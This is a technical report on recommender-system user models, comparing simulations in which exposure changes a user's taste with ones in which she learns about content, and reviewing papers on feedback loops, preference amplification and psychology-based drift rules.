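# Recommender user models: telling taste drift from learning about content

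## Two reasons a user's choices change

A recommender system is software that picks a few films, videos, products or other items to show a person from a catalogue too large to look through. These picks account for much of what people watch. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 figure from YouTube of 70% of views and a 2016 figure for Netflix of 80% of hours streamed.

People who use a recommender system for months often come to choose different things than they did at first. A viewer who never opened a documentary may start watching two a week. Her taste may have changed, or she may have the same taste and have learned that documentaries suit it. Researchers have built simulated users based on each explanation, and their choice of model affects how much influence over people they attribute to the recommender.

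### How a recommender scores items

Many recommenders describe each user and each item by a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains the method with films. Each film gets a number on each of perhaps 20 to 100 factors. Some factors have an obvious meaning, such as comedy versus drama, and others have none that a person could name. The user's vector has one number for each factor, which measures how much she likes films that rank high on it. To score a film, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's number for the same factor and adds up the results. This sum is the inner product, or dot product, of the two vectors.

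In a model with just two factors, "documentary" and "violent", a user with the vector (0.8, −0.2) likes documentaries and mildly dislikes violence. For her, a war documentary with the vector (1, 0.5) scores 0.8 × 1 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = 0.7. A fitting procedure sets the user's numbers to the values that best reproduce her past ratings or clicks.

*BACH* (Nguyen, Albert and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, still describes inner-product scoring as the "workhorse" of large-scale retrieval. *UNIQUE* (2026) describes how Mobile Baidu's feed ranks hundreds of thousands of candidates this way and passes the top 10,000 to a finer ranking stage. *BACH* gives each user several vectors, because a single vector works badly for people with unrelated interests. The extra vectors describe what a user chooses more fully, but none of their numbers represents what she expects of an item or how sure she is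 of that expectation.

A choice model turns a score into a prediction about behaviour. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) uses the logistic function, which converts a score s into a click probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and the war documentary's 0.7 gives 67%. When the user picks one of several items, modellers usually use the softmax instead, which makes each item's probability proportional to e raised to its score.

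A slate is the set of items on the screen at one time. The policy is the rule that picks the next slate based on all the slates and choices so far. A policy may show the items with the highest scores, or it may choose partly at random. Kalimeris and colleagues use a softmax for this step too, with a setting that ranges from showing all items about equally often to showing only the top item.

The system then records the user's engagement, which means clicks, viewing time, ratings and similar behaviour that the operator wants more of. After each response, the system adjusts the user's vector. In the Facebook model, it adds a small multiple of (y − p) times the item's vector, where y is 1 for a click and 0 for none, and p is the click probability that the system had predicted. If the user above clicks on the war documentary and the multiple is 0.1, her vector goes from (0.8, −0.2) to about (0.83,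 −0.18). The next slate will favour similar films slightly more. This is a feedback loop because the slate affects the click, the click affects the vector, and the vector affects the next slate.

### Why researchers simulate users

The log of such a system records slates, clicks and viewing times, but not how much the user would enjoy each item. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats preferences as hidden, and inferring them from clicks requires assuming a choice model.

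The second gap in logs is that they record responses only to what the old policy showed, so an operator can't tell from them how people would have responded to something else. A live experiment can answer that, but *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) notes that such experiments are costly and may make the service worse for the people in them.

A user simulator gets around both gaps. It is a program that stands in for users, choosing items and changing state as it goes. T-RECS, an open-source package for building such simulations, runs the following loop at each time step:

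1. The recommender predicts a score for every user and item, by default as an inner product.
2. It shows each user a set of items, sometimes with a few random ones mixed in to represent things people find on their own.
3. Each simulated user chooses according to her actual preferences.
4. The recommender records the choices and updates its internal state.
5. A separate module takes measurements, for example of how far the predicted scores are from the actual ones.

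Lucherini and colleagues keep users' actual preferences and the recommender's predictions of them in separate data structures. The predictions can therefore be wrong, and a researcher can measure by how much, which is impossible with a real log.

The drawback of a simulator is that whoever writes it decides what is true in it. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) defines simulation as experiments that rest on assumptions about user behaviour. If the program has a variable for taste but none for what the user expects, it can only represent a lasting change in what she picks from the same slate as a change in taste. Simulators built on large language models, which play a user from a written description, have the same problem. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (2026) warns that their apparent realism can mislead.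 In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, a trait that should have governed only how long a simulated user browsed also interfered with her preferences.

### Taste, belief and revealed interest

A person can be wrong about what she will enjoy, and with some goods she can hardly avoid it. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can judge by inspection before purchase from those she cannot. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates the distinction, giving the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of the second. Goods whose value a person can learn only by consuming them are called experience goods.

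Films are a standard example. Before watching, a viewer knows the genre, the cast, the director and perhaps the trailer, and has some sense of whether the idea appeals to her. She finds out whether the film will hold her attention by watching it. Moretti (2008), in *Social Learning and Peer Effects in Consumption*, looked for signs of this in the American box office from 1982 to 2000, using the number of opening-weekend screens to measure what cinema owners expected. Their forecasts were sometimes badly wrong, even though they had money at stake. *Pretty Woman* opened on 1,325 screens, more than the average film, and still far exceeded expectations with about $23 million in its first weekend. Films that beat the forecast then lost their audience more slowly than films that fell short of it. The effect was smaller for sequels, where audiences have a firmer idea of what they will get, and a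 poor opening due to bad weather had no significant effect on later sales. These results are consistent with audiences correcting their expectations as they hear about a film from others. However, the data are national totals, so they do not show any individual viewer changing her mind.

Taste is how much a user would enjoy an item if she were fully informed about it. Belief is how much she expects to enjoy it before consuming it, together with how sure she is. If she expects little, one good film gives her more reason to revise her view when she is very unsure than when she is certain.

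Ordinary logs record neither beliefs nor tastes, but people can report their beliefs. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) asked users of the film site MovieLens what rating they would expect to give a film they had not seen, and how certain they were on a scale from 1 to 5 (*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*).

Clicks measure a third quantity, revealed interest, which mixes taste with belief. A user who skips every documentary may know that they bore her, or she may have no idea whether she would like them, and the log shows no clicks in either case. Operators tend to overlook this difference. *UNIQUE*, for instance, treats a rise in total viewing time as a sign that the recommended items match users' interests better. The rise may well be such a sign, but only if "interests" means revealed interest.

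Taste drift is a change in a user's taste itself, whether exposure or something else causes it. Learning is a change in her beliefs after she consumes an item or receives information, while her taste stays the same. Some simulations give the user a single preference that changes with exposure, while others keep taste fixed and let beliefs change. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) take the second approach in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, noting that a user's underlying preferences may be stable while she has incomplete information about them.

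The worry behind much of this research is preference amplification, in which repeated recommendation pushes a user's taste further in the direction the recommender already favours. Kalimeris and colleagues, whose paper has the term in its title, describe it more loosely, as a user's interest narrowing toward the recommended content. In their example, a user who is curious about objectionable videos is shown more and more of them and may eventually seek them out. The looser description would also cover a user who merely discovers what she likes, since her observed interest narrows too, but the stricter definition excludes her because her taste hasn't changed.

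### Two documentary viewers

Suppose a viewer's true taste for documentaries is 0.8, on a scale where 0 is indifference. She has hardly seen any. She initially expects her taste to be 0, with a variance of 1, so she is quite unsure. Her enjoyment of each documentary she watches is a noisy signal of her taste. It averages 0.8 but varies with the film and her mood, also with a variance of 1.

The usual rule for combining such information, which Moretti also uses, is a weighted average in which each piece counts in proportion to its precision, the inverse of its variance. Here the initial expectation has precision 1 and so does every signal. After nine documentaries the signals together carry nine tenths of the weight and the initial expectation one tenth. If the nine signals average 0.8, she now expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. Her variance has fallen to 1/10. (Luck matters. Across many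 viewers like her the expectation after nine films would average 0.72, with about two in three falling between 0.42 and 1.02.)

A second viewer starts out indifferent to documentaries, with a true taste of 0, and she knows it. The recommender keeps showing them and she watches some. Watching them changes her taste, which reaches 0.72 after nine documentaries. She is aware of the change as it happens, so her expectation matches her taste throughout.

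The two viewers can easily be made to agree along the way as well as at the end. Suppose each documentary moves the second viewer's taste part of the remaining distance towards 0.8: half for the first film, a third for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. Suppose also that both viewers click by the logistic rule, applied to 4 times what they expect so that the rise is easy to see, and that neither dislikes uncertainty.

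| Documentaries watched | First viewer's taste | First viewer's expectation (variance) | Second viewer's taste and expectation | Click probability, either viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 (1.00) | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.40 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 (0.25) | 0.60 | 92% |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.72 (0.10) | 0.72 | 95% |

The drift rule is contrived to produce this match, and real viewers would not match so closely. But an operator who sees only the last column cannot tell the two women apart.

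Watching taught the first viewer about documentaries, but it changed the second viewer's taste. A recommender that keeps one number per user for documentaries will have raised it from about 0 to about 0.72 in both cases, so the number can't be used to tell them apart. Letting the user's vector vary over time does not distinguish the two cases either. Koren and colleagues do this to follow changing preferences, such as those of a fan of psychological thrillers who becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later. It improves prediction, which was their aim, but the same changing vector would fit someone who would have liked crime dramas all along but had not yet tried any.

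Engagement figures are no better a guide. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well on these figures, as long as she stayed engaged. There is one case of amplification here, but an auditor who attributes every rise in documentary clicks to amplification will report two, and one who attributes every rise to learning will report none.

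## Models with one preference that moves with exposure

In many user models, a single vector determines what a person chooses and also changes over time. Such a model can reproduce the clicks of both documentary viewers, but it can only represent the first viewer's discovery as a change in taste.

The models differ in their update rule, the formula that computes the user's next preference vector from her current one. In some models, the formula doesn't include recommendations. In others, each item the user sees or chooses moves her vector slightly, in a direction the formula determines in advance.

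### Drift that ignores recommendations

*Streaming Recommender Systems* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that predicts ratings as new data arrive. Each user's vector follows Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Its change over any period is random, with an average of zero and a variance proportional to the length of the period. If the variance is 0.01 per month, a user whose preference for documentaries starts at 0.5 has about a two-in-three chance of being between 0.2 and 0.8 nine months later. Item vectors change in the same way, and a new user's vector starts near the average of existing users' vectors.

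This works well for keeping predictions up to date, because the longer a user has been away, the more weight the system gives to her next rating. But the random push has no preferred direction, and the formula doesn't include recommendations. If a recommender were changing people's tastes, the fitted vectors would move too, but the model would treat the movement as random.

### Moving toward what the user chooses

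T-RECS, the simulation package by Lucherini and colleagues described earlier, has an optional drift step that runs right after the user picks an item. It rotates the user's actual preference vector toward the item's vector along the arc between them, a technique called spherical linear interpolation. Suppose a user's vector points entirely along "comedy" and she picks a film whose vector points entirely along "documentary", at a right angle to hers. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining angle, her vector has turned 9 degrees after the first documentary and 17.1 degrees after the second. Her score for documentaries rises from 0 to 0.16 and then to 0.29, while her score for comedies falls from 1 to 0.96 over the two steps.

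In this model, choosing a film shifts the user's preference whether or not she enjoyed it. Researchers can replace this rule with their own drift function.

In *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021) simulate users whose preferences move toward or away from recommended topics depending on how much they enjoy the items they get. A rule of this kind multiplies an influence rate, the user's enjoyment of the item and the item's topic vector, then adds the result to the user's preference vector. The simulation is mainly about content creators, who may leave the platform if nobody sees their work.

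The viewer from the earlier example has the vector (0.8, −0.2) and scores the war documentary (1, 0.5) at 0.7. If the influence rate is 0.1 and her enjoyment equals her score, watching the film changes her vector to (0.87, −0.165). She would then score another film with the same vector at 0.79. If her enjoyment had been negative, her vector would have moved away from the film's.

The drift rule uses nearly the same arithmetic as a recommender correcting its estimate of a user's taste after a click. But the drift rule's vector represents the taste itself, so an update means that the user has changed, whereas the recommender's correction improves its estimate of a taste that has stayed the same.

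### When interests run to extremes

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues asked under what conditions such rules drive a user's interests to extremes. Their simulated user's interest in each item is a real number. When she sees an item, she clicks on it with probability equal to the logistic function of that number. A click raises her interest in the item by a fixed amount δ, and passing it over lowers it by the same amount. Her response to one item does not affect her interest in the others.

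At an interest of 0, she clicks half the time, so her interest doesn't change on average. At an interest of 1, she clicks 73% of the time, and the average step is 0.73δ − 0.27δ = 0.46δ upward. At an interest of 3, it is 0.91δ. Below zero, the average steps are the same size but downward. Chance eventually moves her interest away from zero, and the further it moves, the larger the average step away from zero becomes.

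Jiang and colleagues define two degrees of degeneracy. Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any given bound, even if they keep coming back. They are strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance eventually exceeds any given bound and stays above it.

Two theorems give sufficient conditions for degeneracy, both for an item that the system shows infinitely often. Apart from a technical condition about continuity, weak degeneracy follows if there is a threshold at or above which interest always has some chance of rising, and at or below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, no single step exceeds a fixed size, and the average step is upward by at least some fixed amount once interest is high enough and downward by at least some fixed amount once it is low enough.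 Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity.

The first theorem's conditions are weak enough to cover even a user who tires of things, whose interest falls by δ when she clicks and rises by δ when she doesn't. Her interest keeps returning to around zero, but over infinite time, runs of steps in one direction occur at every length, however unlikely each one is. She is therefore weakly degenerate, though she would look stable over any realistic period. Strong degeneracy requires a tendency to move away from zero, which is built in by the assumption that interest rises after a click and falls otherwise.

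The simulation had one user, 100 items and slates of five, and it ran for 5,000 steps, 30 times over. Jiang and colleagues drew the starting interests at random between −1 and 1, and each item's δ between −0.01 and 0.01. They compared five recommenders:

- Optimal Oracle knows every item's δ and always shows the five largest.
- Oracle knows the user's current interests and shows the five highest.
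- Thompson sampling learns from clicks, choosing items partly at random according to how good they might plausibly be.
- UCB also learns from clicks, gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown, and tries every item before it repeats any.
- Random picks five items blindly.

Speed here means the distance of the user's interests from their starting point, divided by the number of steps. Interests moved fastest by far with Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. With every recommender except Random, the slate and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

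The random recommender also leads to extremes, because the outward push comes from the user's rule and the recommender only affects how often that rule operates. With five of 100 items on each slate, an item appears about once in 20 steps, or 250 times in 5,000. At the largest δ, the user's interest in it can move by about 2.5 over those 5,000 steps, compared with 50 for an item on every slate. The theorem still applies because it requires only that the item appear infinitely often, which it does if the process runs forever. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can only speed up or slow down the process.

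The second theorem implies that interest goes to infinity for only about half the items in the simulation, not for all of them as the paper states. Where δ is negative, a click lowers interest and the average step points back toward zero, so the theorem does not apply.

The tested remedies all limit how often any one item comes back. In runs of 10,000 steps, Random and UCB stopped degenerating when the catalogue grew with the square root of time. Thompson sampling needed linear growth, and the two oracles degenerated regardless. Adding small amounts of noise to Oracle's knowledge of the user sped up degeneration, because it helped Oracle find items with a faster drift. Larger amounts slowed it.

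An appendix to the same paper includes a rule under which interest need not grow without limit. The next interest is (1 + k) times the current one plus a constant b. If k is positive, interest generally grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k wherever it started. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.08, it settles at 0.8, much as the first documentary viewer's expectation approaches her true taste of 0.8. The mathematics is sound for either sign of k, but Jiang and colleagues used synthetic data, so they could not estimate k from real users. They acknowledge that real interests are hidden and that studying degeneration in practice would require a good proxy for them.

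### A user who stays ahead of her predicted score

In that model, liking one war documentary has no bearing on the next. Kalimeris and colleagues object that recommenders work precisely by generalising from one item to similar ones, and that Jiang and colleagues leave out how the system decides what to recommend. Their own model includes a full recommender, with the softmax selection and the click-by-click corrections described earlier. They pair it with a user whose responses depend on a drift function of the item's score s:

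r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

The function has the same sign as the score. It peaks at about 1 when the score is 0.7 and then declines, on the assumption that someone with a firm opinion of an item is unlikely to change it much.

A user's sensitivity, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. If the system predicts that she will like an item with probability p, she actually likes it with probability

π = p + γ × α × r(s)

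where α is 1 − p for positive scores and p for negative ones, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the war documentary, where the system predicts 67%, a user with γ = 0.5 has an actual probability of about 83%. For an item with a score of 3, the actual and predicted probabilities differ by only 0.002 percentage points.

This model defines how much the user likes each item as the system's predicted score, moved slightly further from zero, so she has no separate preference vector. If the system mistakenly gives a comedy a positive score, she likes it even more than that score indicates.

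Under this definition, the system can settle at only one point. As before, each response adds a small multiple of (y − p)x to the system's user vector u, where x is the item's vector and y is the response (1 or 0). On average y equals π, so the average correction is proportional to γ × α × r(s) × x. Since r(s) has the same sign as s, and s is the inner product u·x, this correction equals some positive number c times (u·x)x.

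A fixed point is a value of the system's user vector u at which the corrections average to zero over all the items the system might show. The inner product of u with each correction is c(u·x)², which is never negative, so the average can be zero only if u·x is zero for every item. If the item vectors span the whole space, so that every direction of taste matters for at least one item, this happens only when u is zero and the system predicts 50% for everything. From any other starting point, the average correction has a positive component along u, so in this averaged version of the model the norm (length) of u grows at every step.

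The proof does not establish how far the vector grows. In a single-item version with γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the average step is 0.17 at a score of 0.7 but only 0.00002 at a score of 3, so growth almost stops at a click probability of about 95%. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the rate of growth open. A longer vector also does not necessarily make every score more extreme, because the vector can change direction as it lengthens.

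They therefore also ran simulations, some with 100,000 invented items and others starting from MovieLens film ratings and Yahoo song ratings. The vector lengthened in every case. The probability of a positive response moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for the rest, and it moved faster for more sensitive users. Recommendations concentrated increasingly on items similar to the user's initial vector. This concentration was weaker and much more variable when the system learned from small random batches of responses instead of the average.

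The real ratings supplied only the item vectors and the initial vectors of 50 users from each site. The drift function determined how those users changed over the next 750 rounds. The MovieLens and Yahoo runs are therefore no better evidence of how tastes change than the runs with invented items.

In further runs, the users leaned from the start toward a rare type of item, which represented objectionable content. The system recommended these items more and more, even when they made up 0.1% of the catalogue. Recommending ordinary items that appealed to the same users led the system to the rare ones.

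Kalimeris and colleagues found that slower learning by the system reduced the effect, and they suggest this as a way to protect users. Under their definition, slower learning could hardly fail to reduce the effect, because the user's liking depends on the system's vector. If the system stopped learning, her preferences would stay fixed even if she watched the same objectionable video a thousand times. A real person's taste, if exposure does affect it, would presumably keep changing whether or not the system was learning.

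### The Facebook experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a different remedy on real users of Facebook's video recommender. A classifier estimated the probability that a video contained borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. The experiment included users for whom such videos made up, on average, more than 25% of what they saw over a week. The system multiplied the scores of borderline videos by 0.1 for 37,000 users in the treatment group, and another 37,000 users served as the control group.

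At the start, both groups saw about the same number of borderline videos. Over three weeks the treatment group saw progressively fewer than the control group, a statistically significant difference. Its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a summary for general readers, drop the "up to".)

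Neither result measures taste. Exposure fell because the experimenters cut the scores. The gap between the groups may have widened because the treated users were losing interest in borderline videos, but it would also have widened if their tastes had not changed and the recommender had lowered its estimates further after getting fewer clicks on those videos.

The rise in interactions also has several possible explanations. These users may never have liked borderline videos as much as their clicks suggested, they may have liked them and grown tired of them, or they may have enjoyed the greater variety. The experimenters could have restored the old scores after three weeks to see whether people returned to their old habits, but the published results cover only exposure and interactions during the treatment.

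The rise is also slightly at odds with the model, in which users like high-scoring items even more than the system predicts. Replacing some of those items with lower-scoring ones should therefore reduce positive responses. The experiment doesn't refute the model, because Facebook's real system is far more complex and its scores may track something other than likes and comments. Whether or not anyone's taste had drifted, the experiment gives an operator a good practical reason to show fewer borderline videos to people who are seeing a lot of them.

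### Biased assimilation

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) give the user a preference vector and work out what a recommender would gain by changing it. They borrow their update rule, biased assimilation, from mathematical work on opinion polarisation. Under this rule, a person moves toward content she agrees with and away from content she disagrees with. After seeing an item q, a user with vector p moves to p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1, where η sets the step size. The inner product p·q, called affinity, runs from −1 to 1.

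Apart from the rescaling, this is the rule from the war documentary example, with η as the influence rate and affinity as enjoyment. If the recommender shows one item repeatedly and η = 0.1, an affinity of 0.1 rises to 0.70 after 24 showings and to 0.996 after 50. An affinity that starts at −0.1 falls toward −1 at the same pace.

A recommender can easily please such a user by finding one item she mildly likes and showing it repeatedly. Compared with a perfect match at every step, the total affinity it loses stays below a fixed limit no matter how long it runs. If it doesn't know which items she likes, it can try one for a while and, if her ratings are negative, switch permanently to another that points in roughly the opposite direction. Dean and Morgenstern observe that, under these dynamics, policies can do well by changing the user's preference while learning very little about her.

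When the system shows the same item to users who all like it at least a little, their preferences converge on that item. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variety mode collapse. It differs from polarisation, where everyone sees the same content and the population splits into two camps.

They therefore propose that the recommender instead aim to keep the user's vector close to where it began. Always showing the item nearest to her taste fails unless the match is exact, because she drifts toward that item. A random mixture can do better. If her taste lies midway between two items, 30 degrees from each, showing both equally often makes their sideways pulls cancel on average. Beyond 45 degrees this stops working, because the items then reinforce any sideways deviation more strongly than they reinforce her original taste. The general result covers larger catalogues and assumes that the user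 becomes less impressionable over time, because with steps of constant size her vector would keep jittering.

This method requires the system to know the user's initial preference vector. Dean and Morgenstern show that ratings can in principle determine that vector locally, even though each recommendation shifts the user's preference slightly, as long as the recommended items cover every direction. They assume that the drift rule is known and the ratings are free of noise.

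It also treats her ratings as a direct measure of her preferences, an assumption they suggest relaxing in future work. This assumption matters a good deal for a user like the first documentary viewer, whose clicks initially suggest indifference. A recommender that mistook this indifference for her taste and aimed to preserve it would try to prevent her from finding out what she likes.

### Later models of the loop

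Newer simulations model users' responses to recommendations differently. *Algorithmic Drift* (2024) gives its simulated users some resistance to the recommender and some inertia in relying on its suggestions. The 2025 version describes each user as taking a random walk from item to item, guided by the recommender. Recommendations therefore influence where the user goes next, whereas in Chang and colleagues' model only chance moved the user's vector. Two metrics measure how the user's behaviour and consumption drift over time, on both synthetic and real-world datasets.

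Letting users resist improves on a rule under which everyone yields at the same rate. However, a user who readily follows suggestions may consume quite different things by the end of the walk yet enjoy any given item as much as before. The subtitle refers to effects on "user preferences", which in this report's terms means revealed interest.

### What these simulations can test

In the three models with theorems, amplification depends on the sign of a single number.

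| Model | Number | If positive | If zero | If negative (small steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | δ, the change in interest after a click | Interest in a repeated item runs to an extreme | Interest stays put | Interest keeps returning toward 0 |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | γ, the user's sensitivity | The system's user vector keeps lengthening | The vector stays put on average | The vector shrinks toward 0 |
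| Dean and Morgenstern | η, the step size | The user ends up fully liking or disliking a repeated item | Her vector stays put | She becomes indifferent to the item |

When γ is zero, for example, the system's predictions are right on average whatever its vector is, so every vector is a fixed point. When γ is negative, the user likes things a little less than predicted, perhaps out of boredom, and the proof of growth becomes a proof of shrinkage. Kalimeris and colleagues rule out both cases by defining γ as a number between 0 and 1. Bhagat and colleagues call users' tendency to reinforce their opinions the "main assumption".

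Whether exposure strengthens people's tastes, weakens them or leaves them unchanged is an empirical question, and psychologists have their own evidence on it. A simulation that assumes exposure strengthens tastes and then finds amplification has not tested whether exposure has that effect.

Such simulations are still useful for other purposes. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) cites Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which has little in common with a real city but shows that a single preference among individual residents is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. In the same way, Jiang and colleagues show that reinforcement is enough to produce extreme interests. They also show which recommenders produce them fastest if reinforcement is at work. Some of these results were hard to predict, such as the finding that a little noise speeds up the process.

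Comparing results across simulations is harder because researchers also define their outcomes differently. Jiang and colleagues measure how far one user's interests move over time, while other studies of filter bubbles measure how similar different users' consumption becomes. Even a small change in the measure can reverse a result, as Winecoff and colleagues found when they re-created a simulation of the second kind, in which users' true preferences never change. The original study paired each user with the person most similar to her according to the recommender's estimates. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true preferences instead, a difference of one line of code among hundreds. With the original pairing, every recommender made users' behaviour more alike than ideal recommendations would have, but with the new pairing, two standard algorithms made it less alike.

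A test of amplification would have to allow for either outcome, for instance by fitting γ to people's actual responses and letting it be zero or negative. Clicks alone would not be enough. The first documentary viewer clicks more often with each film, and a system that learns from her clicks will tend to lag behind and predict too few. The fitted γ would then be positive, even though her taste has been 0.8 all along.

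## Drift rules taken from psychology

Psychologists have measured how repeated exposure affects liking, and some recommender researchers have built update rules on their results. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) require a drift model to rest on an effect documented in experiments and to make plausible predictions in simulation across a range of recommenders and starting points. The last step of their method is a comparison with data from a working system, which they did not carry out.

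In the simulations, a user has a preference vector π and rates an item with vector v at the inner product of the two, plus noise. The recommender estimates π from these ratings. One recommender picks items at random, one shows a single item repeatedly, and a greedy one always shows the item with the highest estimated score. The others use softmax selection with a parameter β, and a larger β concentrates the recommendations on high-scoring items. The patterns were much the same when the recommender was given the exact π, so they come from the users' update rules and not from estimation errors.

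### Mere exposure

People tend to like a thing more after encountering it repeatedly, even if the encounters bring no benefit. Many experiments on this effect use meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. In *The mere exposure effect for consumer products*, Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield (2013) studied a case closer to recommendation. They invented plausible products that no participant could have seen before and varied how often each one appeared. Curmei and colleagues report that each additional exposure raised the attractiveness rating by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the context drew attention to the product.

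The update rule moves the user a fixed fraction γ of the way toward whatever the recommender shows her:

next π = π + γ(v − π)

With γ = 0.1, watching the war documentary (1, 0.5) moves the viewer from (0.8, −0.2) to (0.82, −0.13), and her score for it rises from 0.7 to 0.755. Unlike the rule in which enjoyment sets the size and direction of the step, this one moves her toward a film even if she hated it.

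The formula also implies two changes that are not part of the psychological effect. First, the score of a repeated item approaches the inner product of v with itself, which is 1.25 for the war documentary, from above or below, so a viewer who started with a score of 2 would like the film less after every showing. Second, her liking for anything the film lacks shrinks by a tenth with each showing. Some experimental evidence supports this second change. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, found that after seeing a stimulus nine times, people liked it more if the other stimuli in the series had appeared less often. The absolute number of showings made no significant difference in that experiment.

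In the simulations, random recommendations keep the user's vector near zero, while the greedy recommender and the one that repeats a single item make it settle on one item. Under softmax selection, the vector wanders through the catalogue indefinitely. With a higher β, it wanders more slowly and further from zero, and ratings are higher.

Experiments most often find that liking rises with exposure and then falls, a shape that none of these paths has. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found this inverted U for visual stimuli but not for sounds. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) did find it in music streaming. The study followed 125,000 users who each encountered at least one track from seven new albums 40 times within two months, and it counted 30 seconds of listening as a sign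 of interest. The fitted curve peaks at the 12th exposure. According to its coefficients, the probability of listening rises by less than one percentage point before the peak and falls by almost five from the peak to the 40th exposure. For classic rock albums, which most listeners presumably knew already, the probability fell from the start.

Anyone who encounters a track 40 times in two months is probably a fan, so these figures are weak evidence about casual listeners. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025), a later study of about 11 million interactions on the streaming service Deezer, included tracks with far fewer repeats and found the peak at around 10 plays.

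### Operant conditioning

Animals and people repeat behaviour that brings rewards. A rat that gets food for pressing a button, for example, presses it more and more often. The experiments closest to recommendation come from consumer psychology. In *A study of preferences in a simulated online shopping experiment* (Fagerstrøm, Arntzen and Foxall, 2010), 40 participants bought products from two online shops. The reward was free shipping, which one shop gave after every fourth purchase on average and the other after every eighth or sixteenth. The rewards did not control the choices of 13 participants. Of the other 27, 18 showed the preferences that the experimenters had arranged for.

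Curmei and colleagues translate this into a rule about surprise. The user compares her rating of an item with a weighted average of her past ratings, in which recent ones count more. The surprise is a number between −1 and 1, and it is positive when the item beats that average. (The published formula has the subtraction the wrong way round and omits a scaling factor, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) After a pleasant surprise she moves toward the item, and after an unpleasant one she moves toward its opposite:

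next π = π + γ × |surprise| × (±v − π)

Suppose the viewer rates the war documentary at 0.7 and γ is 0.1. If her past ratings average 0.2, her score for the film rises to about 0.716. If they average 1.2, it falls to about 0.642. Both surprises are 0.5 in size, but the disappointment changes her score more than three times as much because her current taste is much further from the opposite of the film than from the film itself. Curmei and colleagues noticed this asymmetry in their simulations and suggest weakening the response to bad surprises.

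In the long run, preferences oscillate. A greedy recommender finds something the user likes, the pleasant surprise makes her like it more, and the recommender shows it again. Her expectations gradually catch up with her ratings, until a small random dip in a rating counts as a disappointment. Her liking drops, and because her expectations fall more slowly than her ratings, the next showing disappoints her too. This continues until she has almost no preferences. Eventually her expectations are so low that something else can surprise her pleasantly, and the cycle begins again.

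Softmax selection often produces a milder version of the same cycle, and a shorter memory for past ratings speeds the cycle up. Curmei and colleagues know of no such oscillation in the psychological literature. They treat the oscillation as a prediction that a platform could check, and as a possible sign that their formula is wrong.

### Hedonic adaptation

Pleasure in something new tends to fade. Curmei and colleagues collect experiments that measured this on 100-point scales. Students' happiness with a sticker they had put on an everyday object fell by 4.5 points in three days. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between the ten-second and one-minute marks, and liking for a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.

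The rule they propose pulls the user toward a fixed baseline vector b:

next π = π + γ(b − π)

Used alone, this rule always brings her vector back to b, whatever the recommender does. Combined with mere exposure, it keeps her vector from moving all the way to an item that the recommender shows repeatedly. With a γ of 0.1 for mere exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, her vector settles ten elevenths of the way from b to that item.

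The formula leaves out the recommended item, so it fits the experiments poorly. A user who starts at her baseline stays there no matter how often she hears the same song, but participants in the song experiment enjoyed the song less as it went on. Adding this rule to mere exposure does not produce the inverted U either. When one item repeats and both steps have a constant size, the user's score for it moves toward a single value without reversing.

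A modeller who cites a documented effect therefore still has a lot of freedom in choosing a formula for it. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three effects to work out when to show advertisements, but its formulas are quite different. It models both mere exposure and adaptation with one function of the number of ads already shown. What it calls "operant conditioning" is annoyance, where each earlier ad reduces the value of the next by an amount that fades exponentially with time. The modelled user has no expectations, so the model cannot represent surprise.

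### Limits on how extreme a user can become

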